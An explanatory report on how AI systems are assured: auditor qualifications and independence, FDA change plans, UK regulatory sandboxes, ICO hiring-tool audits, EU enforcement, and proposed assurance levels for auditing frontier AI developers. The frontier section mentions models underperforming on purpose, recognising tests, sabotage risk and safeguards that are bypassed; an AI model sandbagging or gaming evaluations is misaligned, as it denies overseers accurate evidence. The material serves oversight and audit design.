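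Every member of an audit team must be able to apply knowledge of AI, management systems and the principles of auditing. The members can divide the technical knowledge of the client's work among themselves, so a team auditing the maker of a medical chatbot might include one person who understands language models and another who understands medicine. Together, they must be able to trace signs of serious harm to the responsible part of the management system. If the chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose, for example, they should be able to tell whether the fault lay in the company's risk assessment, testing or update procedure. The person who reads their report and decides whether to grant the certificate needs the same knowledge.

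ISO/IEC 42006 leaves each certifier to define how deep its auditors' knowledge must be. One certifier might require auditors to have built language models, while another might accept a week's course. The accreditor then has to judge whether the second certifier's requirement is too lax.

The rules on independence are more definite. A certifier can't advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out their internal audits, under any name. It may teach public courses that contain only generic information, and may point out possible improvements during an audit, as long as it doesn't recommend specific solutions. It also needs insurance or similar cover in proportion to its clients' turnover.

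In the UK, UKAS checks that certifiers meet these requirements, partly by watching their auditors at work. In September 2025 UKAS was observing audits in the UK, the US, China and India. Seven certifiers were close to finishing the accreditation process and twelve more had applied. BSI (2025) announced on November 17 that it was the first to be accredited, almost two years after ISO/IEC 42001 was published. ISOQAR had followed by March 2026, as Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reports, and LRQA has since announced its own accreditation. The pilot is now over, and UKAS is inviting further applications, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

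UKAS has also started to accredit bodies that certify people. According to the roadmap, none of the certificates then available in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. PECB (2026), a training and certification company, says it became the first to be accredited, on August 18, 2026, for its "lead implementer" and "lead auditor" schemes. Both are based on ISO/IEC 42001, so they cover how a company manages AI rather than how to test a CV-ranking tool.

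UKAS checks the auditors it accredits, and foreign accreditors periodically evaluate UKAS. But UKAS examines only organisations that apply for accreditation. A firm that sells bias audits without it breaks no rule, and nobody inspects its work.

### When the assessed company pays

In most of these arrangements, the company under assessment picks and pays the assessor. If an auditor fails the ranking tool, the supplier may hire someone else next year. The auditor can keep the contract without lying, by testing a smaller sample, accepting the supplier's own data, or describing a serious fault as minor.

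Letting suppliers choose their auditors is a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool has a fault that each auditor has a 20% chance of missing. If the supplier hires five auditors whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The supplier can then publish the clean report and withhold the others.

*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, defines an assessor as a third party only if it has no contract with the company it assesses. By this definition, an auditor hired by the supplier is a second party, however careful it is. Much of the "third-party" market in the UK roadmap would not qualify, because it consists of firms that sell assurance to clients.

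Disclosure is the cheapest remedy. Each audit report could state who chose the auditor, what they paid and what other work the auditor does for them. Suppliers would also have to register every audit before it began, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that they couldn't hide bad reports. An employer shown one clean report could then see that the supplier had registered five audits. Disclosure doesn't remove the auditor's incentive to please the client, though, and it helps only buyers who know what to look for.

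Cooling-off periods stop assessors from assessing their own work. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier that has carried out a client's internal audits should normally wait two years before certifying the same management system. The same gap applies to individual auditors who have worked as consultants for the client. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed why such rules matter. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. But cooling-off periods address only past work, not an auditor's hope of being hired again, and in a field with few qualified people they also reduce the number available.

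Under pooled funding, an auditor's fee no longer depends on the client. Suppliers would pay into a common fund, which would assign each of them an auditor and pay that auditor a fixed fee. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a version of this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories in the control group chose and paid their auditors as usual. In the other group, auditors were assigned at random, were paid from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

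The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pool alone. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of chimney smoke than of a language model, because there is an accepted way to measure smoke. If two auditors disagree about whether a ranking tool is fair, they may have used different definitions of fairness. And a supplier with a weak product wouldn't join a pool voluntarily, so the law would probably have to require it.

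After Enron's collapse, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee financial auditors. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects a selection of audits and punishes bad work. Companies still pay their auditors, but a lenient auditor now risks a fine or the loss of its registration. The same law had independent directors choose the auditor, instead of the managers whose accounts are being audited. Even with this oversight, the board's staff reported that in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors often pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, but without inspections nobody would have known about these failures.

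A similar body for AI, unlike UKAS, would have compulsory rules and would inspect audits of particular systems as well as the organisations that carry them out. It would also need standards to inspect against. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) points out that accountants already have a general standard, ISAE 3000, that can apply to AI, though whether it is sufficient is debatable. An inspector could use it to check whether an auditor was independent and had enough evidence for its conclusion, but not to decide which measure of bias the auditor should have used.

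In a voluntary market like the UK's, disclosure and cooling-off periods are the realistic options for now. The consortium's code of ethics is supposed to cover independence, so it could require both. Nothing planned for the consortium's first year would change who pays.

### Whether to create a profession now

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training to find out what a profession would need. Much of the case for building one soon is practical. Small assurance firms told DSIT that they struggle to recruit, and existing training is expensive and often of little practical use to auditors. Firms therefore train people themselves, each in its own way. A recognised qualification would give newcomers something to study for and help buyers screen out assessors who offer little more than a spreadsheet template.

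A profession can also help auditors resist pressure to soften a finding, if its code of conduct forbids doing so and colleagues elsewhere would refuse too. Groves and colleagues want the industry to develop such norms alongside formal rules. They note that governments have turned towards deregulation, leaving more of the work to the market, where buyers need some sign of quality.

Interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and how to apply it in an actual audit. They generally favoured certification but disagreed about who should provide it, and some doubted that it would make practice consistent enough to improve results. Some had also found that standards narrow an audit because assessors check only what the standard lists.

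Licensing people before there are agreed methods could make this worse, because an exam needs right answers. Suppose it asks whether a ranking tool is fair if it shortlists men and women at the same rate. An examiner who relies on the four-fifths rule would accept "yes" and mark a candidate wrong for using a different definition of fairness. Structural engineers can sit exams because their calculations predict fairly well when a beam will break. Few AI tests have a similar record of predicting what will happen. Like a weak standard, a licence based on weak methods would be hard to undo, because people would have paid to qualify under it.

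This is more harmful if the scheme is compulsory. Under voluntary certification, an employer can still hire an uncertified statistician who has a better test, but a licensing requirement would make that illegal.

Groves and colleagues propose modular certification, with separate tracks for different specialisms. DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute supports this approach. It found that people who audit a company's governance need more leadership and strategic skills, while those who test models need deeper technical knowledge. Tracks could also open at different times. Examiners could already test whether a candidate can draw a fair sample, calculate a margin of error and recognise a conflict of interest. It would be harder to examine candidates on how to tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested, because researchers don't yet agree on the answer.

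The UK's code and register avoid the worst of the risk for now because they are voluntary. But Buckley wants the government to treat procurement staff as AI governance decision-makers, and techUK reports that some already write governance requirements into contracts. If enough large buyers insist on registered assessors, registration will work much like a licence, whether or not the assessment methods are ready.

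## How regulators examine AI systems in use

An auditor hired by a supplier sees only what the supplier agrees to show. Regulators can in principle insist on more. Depending on the country and the product, they can keep a system off the market, demand its documents or order its withdrawal. But much of their work on AI so far has relied on companies cooperating voluntarily.

### Approval with the changes agreed in advance

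The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has traditionally evaluated a medical device at one point in time and expected it to stay largely the same. A maker that wants to change the device significantly generally has to apply again. This approach suits hardware such as a pacemaker better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

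The FDA handles planned changes to AI devices through the predetermined change control plan, which it first proposed in 2019. The maker describes future changes in its application, and the FDA authorises the device and the plan together. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), since reissued (FDA, 2025), calls for a description of each planned change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of the risks, including those of making several changes together. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and what test result counts as a pass.

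The maker can then release a listed change without a new application if it follows the protocol and the change passes. If the change fails, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. A maker that departs from its plan risks a court order or the seizure of its products.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that reads chest X-rays and moves patients who may have a misplaced feeding tube up the radiologist's queue. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original version finds 85% of misplaced tubes. The plan lets the maker replace it with a retrained version if the 95% confidence interval for the new version's detection rate lies wholly above 85% and false alarms don't increase. Two radiologists must confirm the position of each tube in the test.

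The maker retrains the software and tests it on X-rays that its developers have never seen, including 400 with misplaced tubes. The new version finds 364 of the 400, or 91%, with a Wilson interval from 87.8% to 93.4%. False alarms stay the same. The update falls within the plan, so the FDA does not need to approve it. The maker changes the label, tells the hospitals, files the results in its own records and releases the new version. If the test had included only 100 misplaced tubes, a score of 91% would have given an interval starting at about 84%, and the update would have failed.

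Next, the maker uses the same X-rays to train the software to detect a collapsed lung, which it does just as accurately. This update falls outside the plan, which covers only feeding tubes. The maker has to apply again because a new kind of finding could significantly affect patients' safety. The first update would also have fallen outside the plan if the maker had asked one radiologist instead of two to confirm the tubes' position. In the FDA's example of ventilator software, the plan lists the change, but the maker still needs a new application because it established the right answers in a different way from the one agreed.

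The guidance also tells makers to compare each new version with both the original and the latest one. Without the comparison to the original, quality could slip gradually. If each update were allowed to be two points worse than the version before, five updates could lower quality by ten points without any of them failing.

### A lung scan tool and its second version

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, analyzes lung scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and a breathing measurement. When that information is missing, the system uses the first version.

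Both versions assessed the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version found 34 of the 83 and the second found 37. Among patients without the disease, the share that the software correctly cleared rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The plan allowed the new version to be up to ten percentage points worse. The 95% range for the change in detection rate ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. The update therefore passed easily, but the data don't establish that the new version is better.

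The ten-point margin is generous. A version that found four fewer patients than the original could probably have passed the same comparison. But the plan also has an absolute requirement that the detection rate be significantly above 30%, which the weaker version would not have met.

The patients' scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the test doesn't show how either version performs on the scanners and patients of 2026. IMVARIA staff co-wrote the paper, and the company keeps the full design of the new model secret.

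### Where change plans fall short

Few makers use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025, also found that most makers did not use a plan, and consider this a missed opportunity.

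A plan works only for changes the maker can foresee. Acceptable changes include compatibility with new equipment, retraining and slight changes to the intended use, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's language model may not know how the next version of that model will behave, so it would struggle to describe the change in advance.

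A chatbot's free-text answers are also harder to grade than X-ray results. Suppose a maker has a language model grade the answers of ten candidate updates and picks the one with the highest grade. The winner may be the best chatbot, or the one whose style the grader scores highest. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI raises the question of how to evaluate AI supervisors, but leaves open what evidence an update chosen by one would need. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language-model graders, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of each update chosen this way. That seems sensible for medical advice, though it would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a plan attractive.

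The FDA also sees the plan in far more detail than the updates. After authorisation, it relies mainly on the maker to run the tests honestly and monitor the results. It recommends that public summaries list the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, and that labels describe the current version's performance. A hospital could use this information to check whether an update matches what the FDA authorised. But makers can leave out trade secrets, and only 77 of the 168 summaries from 2024 gave the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients the evidence came from.

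### Testing alongside the regulator

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) offers its AI Live Testing service to firms that are ready to use AI in live markets. Each firm brings its own system. The FCA and its technical partner, the assurance company Advai, advise the firm as it checks its risk management and plans its monitoring, but they do not issue a certificate.

The first group of firms joined the FCA's AI live testing in late 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo, Santander and four others, according to Professional Paraplanner's *FCA announces second cohort for AI live testing* (2026). The second group has eight firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, as Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* reports. Scottish Widows is in both groups, so there are 14 different firms in total. The second group started testing in April 2026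 and is due to finish by the end of the year. Its systems include tools that support investment decisions, tools that detect money laundering and agents that make payments.

The FCA does not appear to have published any test results by early December 2026, so outsiders have little to learn from. The FCA (2026) promised a report on good and poor practice later in 2026. In *FS25/5*, its response to 67 comments on the scheme, it also promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. By then, more than a year will have passed since the first group joined, and some of the models it tested will probably be out of use.

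The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, has published much more about its AI Airlock. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies and regulators test how existing rules apply to new products. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four case studies from the first year, which ended in March 2025. For the second phase, 51 developers applied and the MHRA chose seven products, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). Experts discussed all seven at workshops, and three also went through tests with data. Even the "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data and did not affect patients' care.

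### What the Airlock found

The clearest results come from TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts doctors' notes. A product that only records what people say needs less regulation than one that influences a diagnosis. About 39% of TORTUS's real-world notes showed signs of going beyond the product's intended purpose when it had no active safeguards, compared with 20% when it did. A disclaimer would not have prevented this, because it doesn't affect what the model writes.

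TORTUS had two safeguards. One, a filter that removes invented content, worked both in the laboratory and in real use. The other, which blocks attempts to manipulate the model, greatly reduced the problem in laboratory tests but made no significant difference in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate it. A regulator that saw only the laboratory results would have thought both were useful.

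Other cases show how hard it is to judge the importance of a change. A new version of PANProfiler, which examines tissue samples for signs of cancer, performed better and kept the same purpose and risk class, but current UK guidance didn't make clear whether the maker could release it without a full reassessment. DeepX AI sorts skin lesions by how urgently they need attention. If a clinic stops asking doctors to confirm the software's results, the risk to patients may rise even though the model hasn't changed.

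The MHRA concluded that change plans work best when their tests use the same measurements as routine monitoring. NHS England developed a plan of this kind for Safe Summarisation, its tool for drafting discharge summaries. The plan covers new prompts, new reference data and a new underlying language model. Monitoring tracks how often the tool invents or omits content, and an update can't go ahead if it misses the limits on those same measures. If the NHS found a fault in use, it could therefore test the fix without devising a new test. But the plan's designers found that a language model can't be the only judge of whether a summary is safe, so clinicians still have to calibrate the model's grades.

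During the tests, UK law had no formal provision for change plans. Draft regulations from 2026 would add one, but only for products that an independent "approved body" already oversees. That excludes the lowest-risk devices and most laboratory tests, including PANProfiler.

The Airlock's evidence has limits. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, with the MHRA advising on the approach. Seven volunteers out of 51 are also unlikely to represent the market. An independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were very satisfied, but it measured their experience of the programme, not patients' safety. Their most consistent request was for clearer rules. The second phase produced 31 recommendations to regulators, companies and others, and did not approve or reject any product.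 The MHRA is passing what it learned to a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare.

The next phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock programme will cost the government £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026). If the MHRA takes on seven products a year, that comes to about £170,000 each, not counting what the companies spend themselves.

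### Auditing hiring tools

From August 2023 to May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited "several" providers and developers of AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job candidates (ICO, 2024). The tools were already on sale, and all the companies took part voluntarily. The ICO left out tools that use generative AI or biometric data.

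The auditors read each company's policies, interviewed its staff and studied its design documents and internal reports, according to ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024). This let them find out whether a supplier tested its tool for bias and what it did with the results. They did not set out to run their own test with matched CVs, so the audits don't show how fair each tool was.

Many suppliers monitored accuracy and bias, often using the four-fifths rule, and most repeated their accuracy tests after launch. But one had released its tool without a planned accuracy test, saying it was "at least better than random". A tool that picked the stronger of two candidates 51% of the time would meet that standard. Another supplier couldn't show how it kept its training and test data separate. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by certain protected characteristics, such as gender or ethnicity.

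Several suppliers guessed candidates' gender or ethnicity, often from their names, and used the guesses to check for bias. The ICO objected that this was often unlawful and not accurate enough to work. Wrong guesses can hide bias. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of men and 22% of women, a ratio of 0.73, which fails the four-fifths rule. If there are equal numbers of men and women and the supplier guesses the gender of one in five wrongly, regardless of who is shortlisted, the rates will appear to be 28.4% and 23.6%, a ratio of 0.83, which passes.

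The ICO made 296 recommendations, of which the companies accepted 97% and partially accepted the rest. In ITPro's *AI recruitment tools are still a privacy nightmare*, one company said it was adding information about AI to its privacy policies and reviewing how it reduced bias in training and testing. The ICO later followed up with companies where serious risks remained, and confirmed that they had started work on its recommendations. This is evidence that firms at least began to change their procedures. It doesn't show whether their tools became fairer, because the ICO reported no comparison of results before and after the changes.

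An audit also goes out of date. The ICO calls its findings a snapshot, and many employers may now be using tools built on the kind of generative AI that the audit left out. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO later spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It found that many were probably letting software make decisions without meaningful human involvement, and that they needed more safeguards than they seemed to have. This was a voluntary exercise and not an audit, so employers with the worst practices may have stayed away. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) promised draft guidance on automated decisions, which will feed into a code of practice.

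The ICO disguises the companies in its case studies, so an employer can't use them to look up a particular product. New York City's hiring law, by contrast, makes employers publish a summary of a bias audit. The ICO also published questions for employers to ask before they buy a tool. These remain useful after the tool is updated, because employers can ask the supplier again.

### What the EU can demand

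Companies can't decline an investigation under the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations on companies that develop general-purpose models. It can start by asking for documents. A company that builds products on a model can complain about its developer, and a panel of independent scientists can warn the Commission about a large-scale risk.

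The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so if the documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a large-scale risk. It can ask for access to the model and its source code. It can then require the developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

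These powers could produce deeper evidence than a plan, a trial or a voluntary audit, though a model may still recognise the Commission's test or be out of date before the experts finish. The Act also gives providers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply, and it excludes most research and testing before a release. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation or imposed a fine under these powers, so their effect in practice is unknown.

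National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of the rules for high-risk systems. Suppose that after December 2027, when the duties for hiring tools start, rejected applicants complain about a CV-ranking tool. The authority can examine the tool's technical documents and the data the supplier used to train and test it. It can ask for the source code if other checks have proved insufficient and it needs the code to judge compliance.

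If the tool breaks the rules, the authority can order the supplier to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the supplier does nothing, the authority can ban the tool in its own country and notify the other countries. Unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps, which can protect applicants there too.

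The process is weakest at the start. Rejected applicants rarely know how a tool ranked them, so they may have no reason to complain. The supplier assesses its own tool before selling it, and an authority with few technical staff may check only a handful of products. Until the duties begin, authorities can act mainly against practices that the Act bans outright, such as most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions.

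### Speed, depth, cost and updates

The table compares the approaches, with the two UK trials on separate lines because they have published such different amounts.

| Approach | Speed | Depth | Main cost | Updates | Evidence others can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | Full review at first, then as fast as the maker can test | Detailed review of the plan, little routine review of each update | The maker's data and testing | Covers those listed in the plan | Planned changes, pass marks and performance on the label |
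| FCA live testing | About nine months for the second group | Close work with a few firms | Staff and expert time for each firm | Firms can study them during the trial | Reports promised, but no test results yet |
| MHRA AI Airlock | About a year from application to report | Detailed, but the companies run the tests | £1.2 million a year from 2026, plus companies' time | Helps write rules for them, but approves none | Case studies, test results and workshop reports |
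| ICO audits | 15 months from the first audits to the report | Documents and interviews | Auditors' and companies' time | Covers one moment | Common faults, good practice and questions for buyers |
| EU enforcement | Weeks to correct a fault, after an investigation of unknown length | Can include data, source code and the model itself | Investigators, experts and legal disputes | Can order a correction, usually after a fault appears | Little so far |

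The hospital's chatbot gets a new model every two weeks, so it would go through about 26 versions in the year between the Airlock's applications and its report. Figures for the first version would therefore be of little use in judging the last. The hospital could still learn what to check from the finding that a safeguard can work in the laboratory but have no effect in a clinic.

Of these approaches, only a change plan sets a test for each new version before release. It could work for the chatbot if the supplier controlled the underlying model, or at least had enough notice to test a replacement. The supplier would also need new test messages often enough to stop its developers tuning the chatbot to the old ones. Doctors would have to agree on the right answers to them, and a small supplier might find this work more expensive than releasing fewer updates.

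Regulators could make their evidence easier to reuse without publishing trade secrets. The FDA could publish a short record of every update made under a plan, including those that failed, with the version number, test size and result. The FCA could report which of its firms' safeguards worked in live use, as the MHRA did for TORTUS. For now, a hospital that wants to know how the current version of a chatbot performs has to rely on the label and the supplier's answers, or run its own tests.

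## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

The hospital can't settle every question about its chatbot with its own tests, because the language model inside was probably built by a frontier developer rather than the supplier. Neither the hospital nor the supplier has any right to inspect that developer. If the developer trains a model carelessly or lets someone tamper with it, the harm can reach every product built on the model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

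The paper counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. It focuses on companies that don't release their models' weights (the numbers that training produces). Several of its authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, such as METR and AIUC, and so stand to benefit from demand for audits.

### Why these companies need a different audit

Much of the evidence about a frontier model is confidential for good reasons. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could help people make one, and describing a safety filter in detail makes it easier to bypass. Other details are trade secrets. Developers therefore can't publish everything, but outsiders who read only a company's summary have to trust the company. An auditor can read the confidential material and report a conclusion. According to Brundage and colleagues,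 most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had no more access than an ordinary customer, and the few who had more worked under private contracts whose terms the public rarely saw.

Risk can also arise before a model goes on sale. A developer may use a new model internally for months, with fewer restrictions and wider access to the company's computers than any customer would get. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards. Auditors who examine only the public product would miss both problems.

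Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor is right about the part of a company they examined but wrong about the company as a whole. An audit may cover the company's safest model and overlook a riskier one made for a single customer, or it may test the right model with a filter that the company later loosens. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out piece by piece once it is part of an agent. A company can also guard its public service well while leaving its research servers exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models, its computing hardware, and how its staff make and record decisions about safety.

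Outside audits would look for four kinds of harm: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier developers, do not cover social harms. An audit that checked only compliance with those laws could have missed the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

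### Four levels of assurance

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit can give. The costs in the table are the paper's own rough estimates, and the last column gives its assessment as of January 2026.

| Level | Length of audit | Estimated cost | When it could be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
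| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | By mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Suppose a developer claims that its newest model can't reliably help anyone carry out a new kind of cyberattack.

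At AAL-1, the auditors have black-box access: they can send the model requests but can't see its internal workings. Unlike ordinary customers, they can also try several versions, read the model's written reasoning, see the probability it assigned to each possible next word, and turn safety filters on and off. They run their own tests, read some internal documents and interview key staff. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence of the ability they were testing for. But they largely accept the company's statements without checking them. They could miss an ability that only expert prompting brings out, and they would not learn of a more dangerous model that the company hadn't mentioned.

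AAL-2 adds partial (gray-box) access to the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The auditors can remove every safeguard. They repeat some of the company's own tests to check the results, look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose, and confirm that the model they were given is the one on sale. They could report, for example, that they had reproduced the cyberattack tests and that the company followed its own rules when it released the model. This would catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still have to assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

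At AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for years, has complete access to the models' internals (white-box access), and may examine any system or decision. One of the main tools is compute accounting, which checks a company's use of its chips much as a financial auditor checks its use of cash. For example, a developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If logged work accounts for only 65 million, the missing 7 million would be enough to run 10,000 chips for 29 days, perhaps to train an undeclared model. The gap might also come from idle time or broken machines, so the auditor has to know how much of that is normal. With good accounts, the auditor could state that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size, provided that the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

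AAL-4 is for readers who think the company would cheat if it could. Several separate teams inspect sites at short notice, check that nobody has altered the logs, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a bounty for reporting hidden computing or theft. An entirely new way of cheating could still get past these measures. Brundage and colleagues model this level on arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check that the other is complying with an AI safety agreement.

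The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as currently very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, so the dates in the table are best read as hopes.

An audit's assurance level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's safety. An AAL-3 audit could show with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. Buyers may well mistake a higher level for a better safety score.

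The same level can also cover very different work. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of a report by Anthropic, on the risk that its models might sabotage work, among the first AAL-1 audits. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, classifies that review as analysis of evidence the company supplied, and distinguishes this from producing new facts, for example by attacking a model's safeguards. Shlegeris finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and other well-known papers conflate the two, because they probably need different skills and might belong in different organisations. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit. That seems a workable way to combine the two, but an audit report should still make clear which facts the auditors established themselves.

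### Letting auditors in without letting secrets out

Developers have reason to worry about giving auditors this much access. An auditor's laptop could become the easiest place to steal a model worth billions of dollars, and an auditor who works for two rivals might carry ideas from one to the other.

Companies in other industries face similar worries when one considers buying another. A "clean team" may study the target's secrets in a closed room and stay out of decisions where that knowledge would give an unfair advantage. Frontier auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on computers it supplies and monitors, with different people seeing different parts. Software can also provide some of this protection. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tried out a system with Anthropic and UK AISI that runs the test in a protected area of a chip, hiding the model from the evaluator and the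 questions from the developer. The trials have covered only small models not in commercial use.

Both developers' and auditors' material needs protection, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its next model on them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's material. They also suggest that auditors plant distinctive strings of text among the questions. If a later model can reproduce the strings, it was probably trained on the test.

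A developer may refuse to give auditors some evidence. Financial auditors can qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence, and the paper recommends that AI auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a developer refuses without good reason. This removes the incentive to hide bad news, but insiders may trust the findings less. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a site that scored developers on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind, who knew more about its security, then found the scores less credible. An auditor could avoid some of this by reporting that a company withheld evidence separately from any finding that a safeguard is weak.

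Audit reports are harder to assess when the auditors saw everything but can't disclose it. They may report a fact that outsiders can't check, such as the number of attacks a filter stopped, or they may report only their conclusion that, based on private evidence, the risk looks low. In the second case, readers have only the auditors' reputation to go on. Giving only a conclusion may be unavoidable when the audit concerns biological weapons, but it is harder to justify when the audit concerns whether managers followed their own release procedure.

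### Findings that lapse

An audit of a frontier model can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower status when one of those conditions no longer holds.

The finding about cyberattacks might hold for one version of the model, with its filter at a given setting, sold through a service that gives it no access to the internet. If the company then connects the model to a web browser, the finding no longer applies, whether or not anyone has proved that the model has become more dangerous. Anyone who looks up the finding should see that it is under review. Aviation rules similarly require an organisation to have its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

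Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so the paper proposes timing reviews to match. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as the safety culture or who can stop a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings.

Monitoring matters because an annual audit can quickly go out of date. If a developer makes an important change every two months and the audit's findings lapse at the first change, the company has a valid audit for only two months of the year. Six new AAL-1 audits a year would fill the gap, but at the paper's prices they would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million, roughly the paper's estimate for continuous access at the higher levels. Repeat audits should be cheaper than the first, but each would still take weeks.

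Nobody has agreed how large a change has to be before an audit finding lapses. If every adjustment counts, no frontier company will have a valid audit, and readers will learn to ignore the warnings. Counting only new models would leave readers unwarned when a company loosens a filter. The auditor and the developer could borrow from the FDA's change plans and list in advance which changes leave a finding intact and which tests each change must pass. At AAL-1, the auditors would still depend on the company to tell them about changes made after the audit ends.

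### How the developers see it

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, published an account of third-party assessment in 2025. It describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's work, testing a safety claim with their own methods, and supplying expertise and staff the developer lacks.

The account is most useful on how outsiders can confirm a developer's findings. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a dangerous ability, an outsider can repeat only the tests for that ability. Reviewers can also check whether a test of biological knowledge measures the ability to make a weapon or just familiarity with microbiology. They can examine the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release, looking for faults such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum acknowledges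 that such reviews describe one point in time, and that documents show how safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

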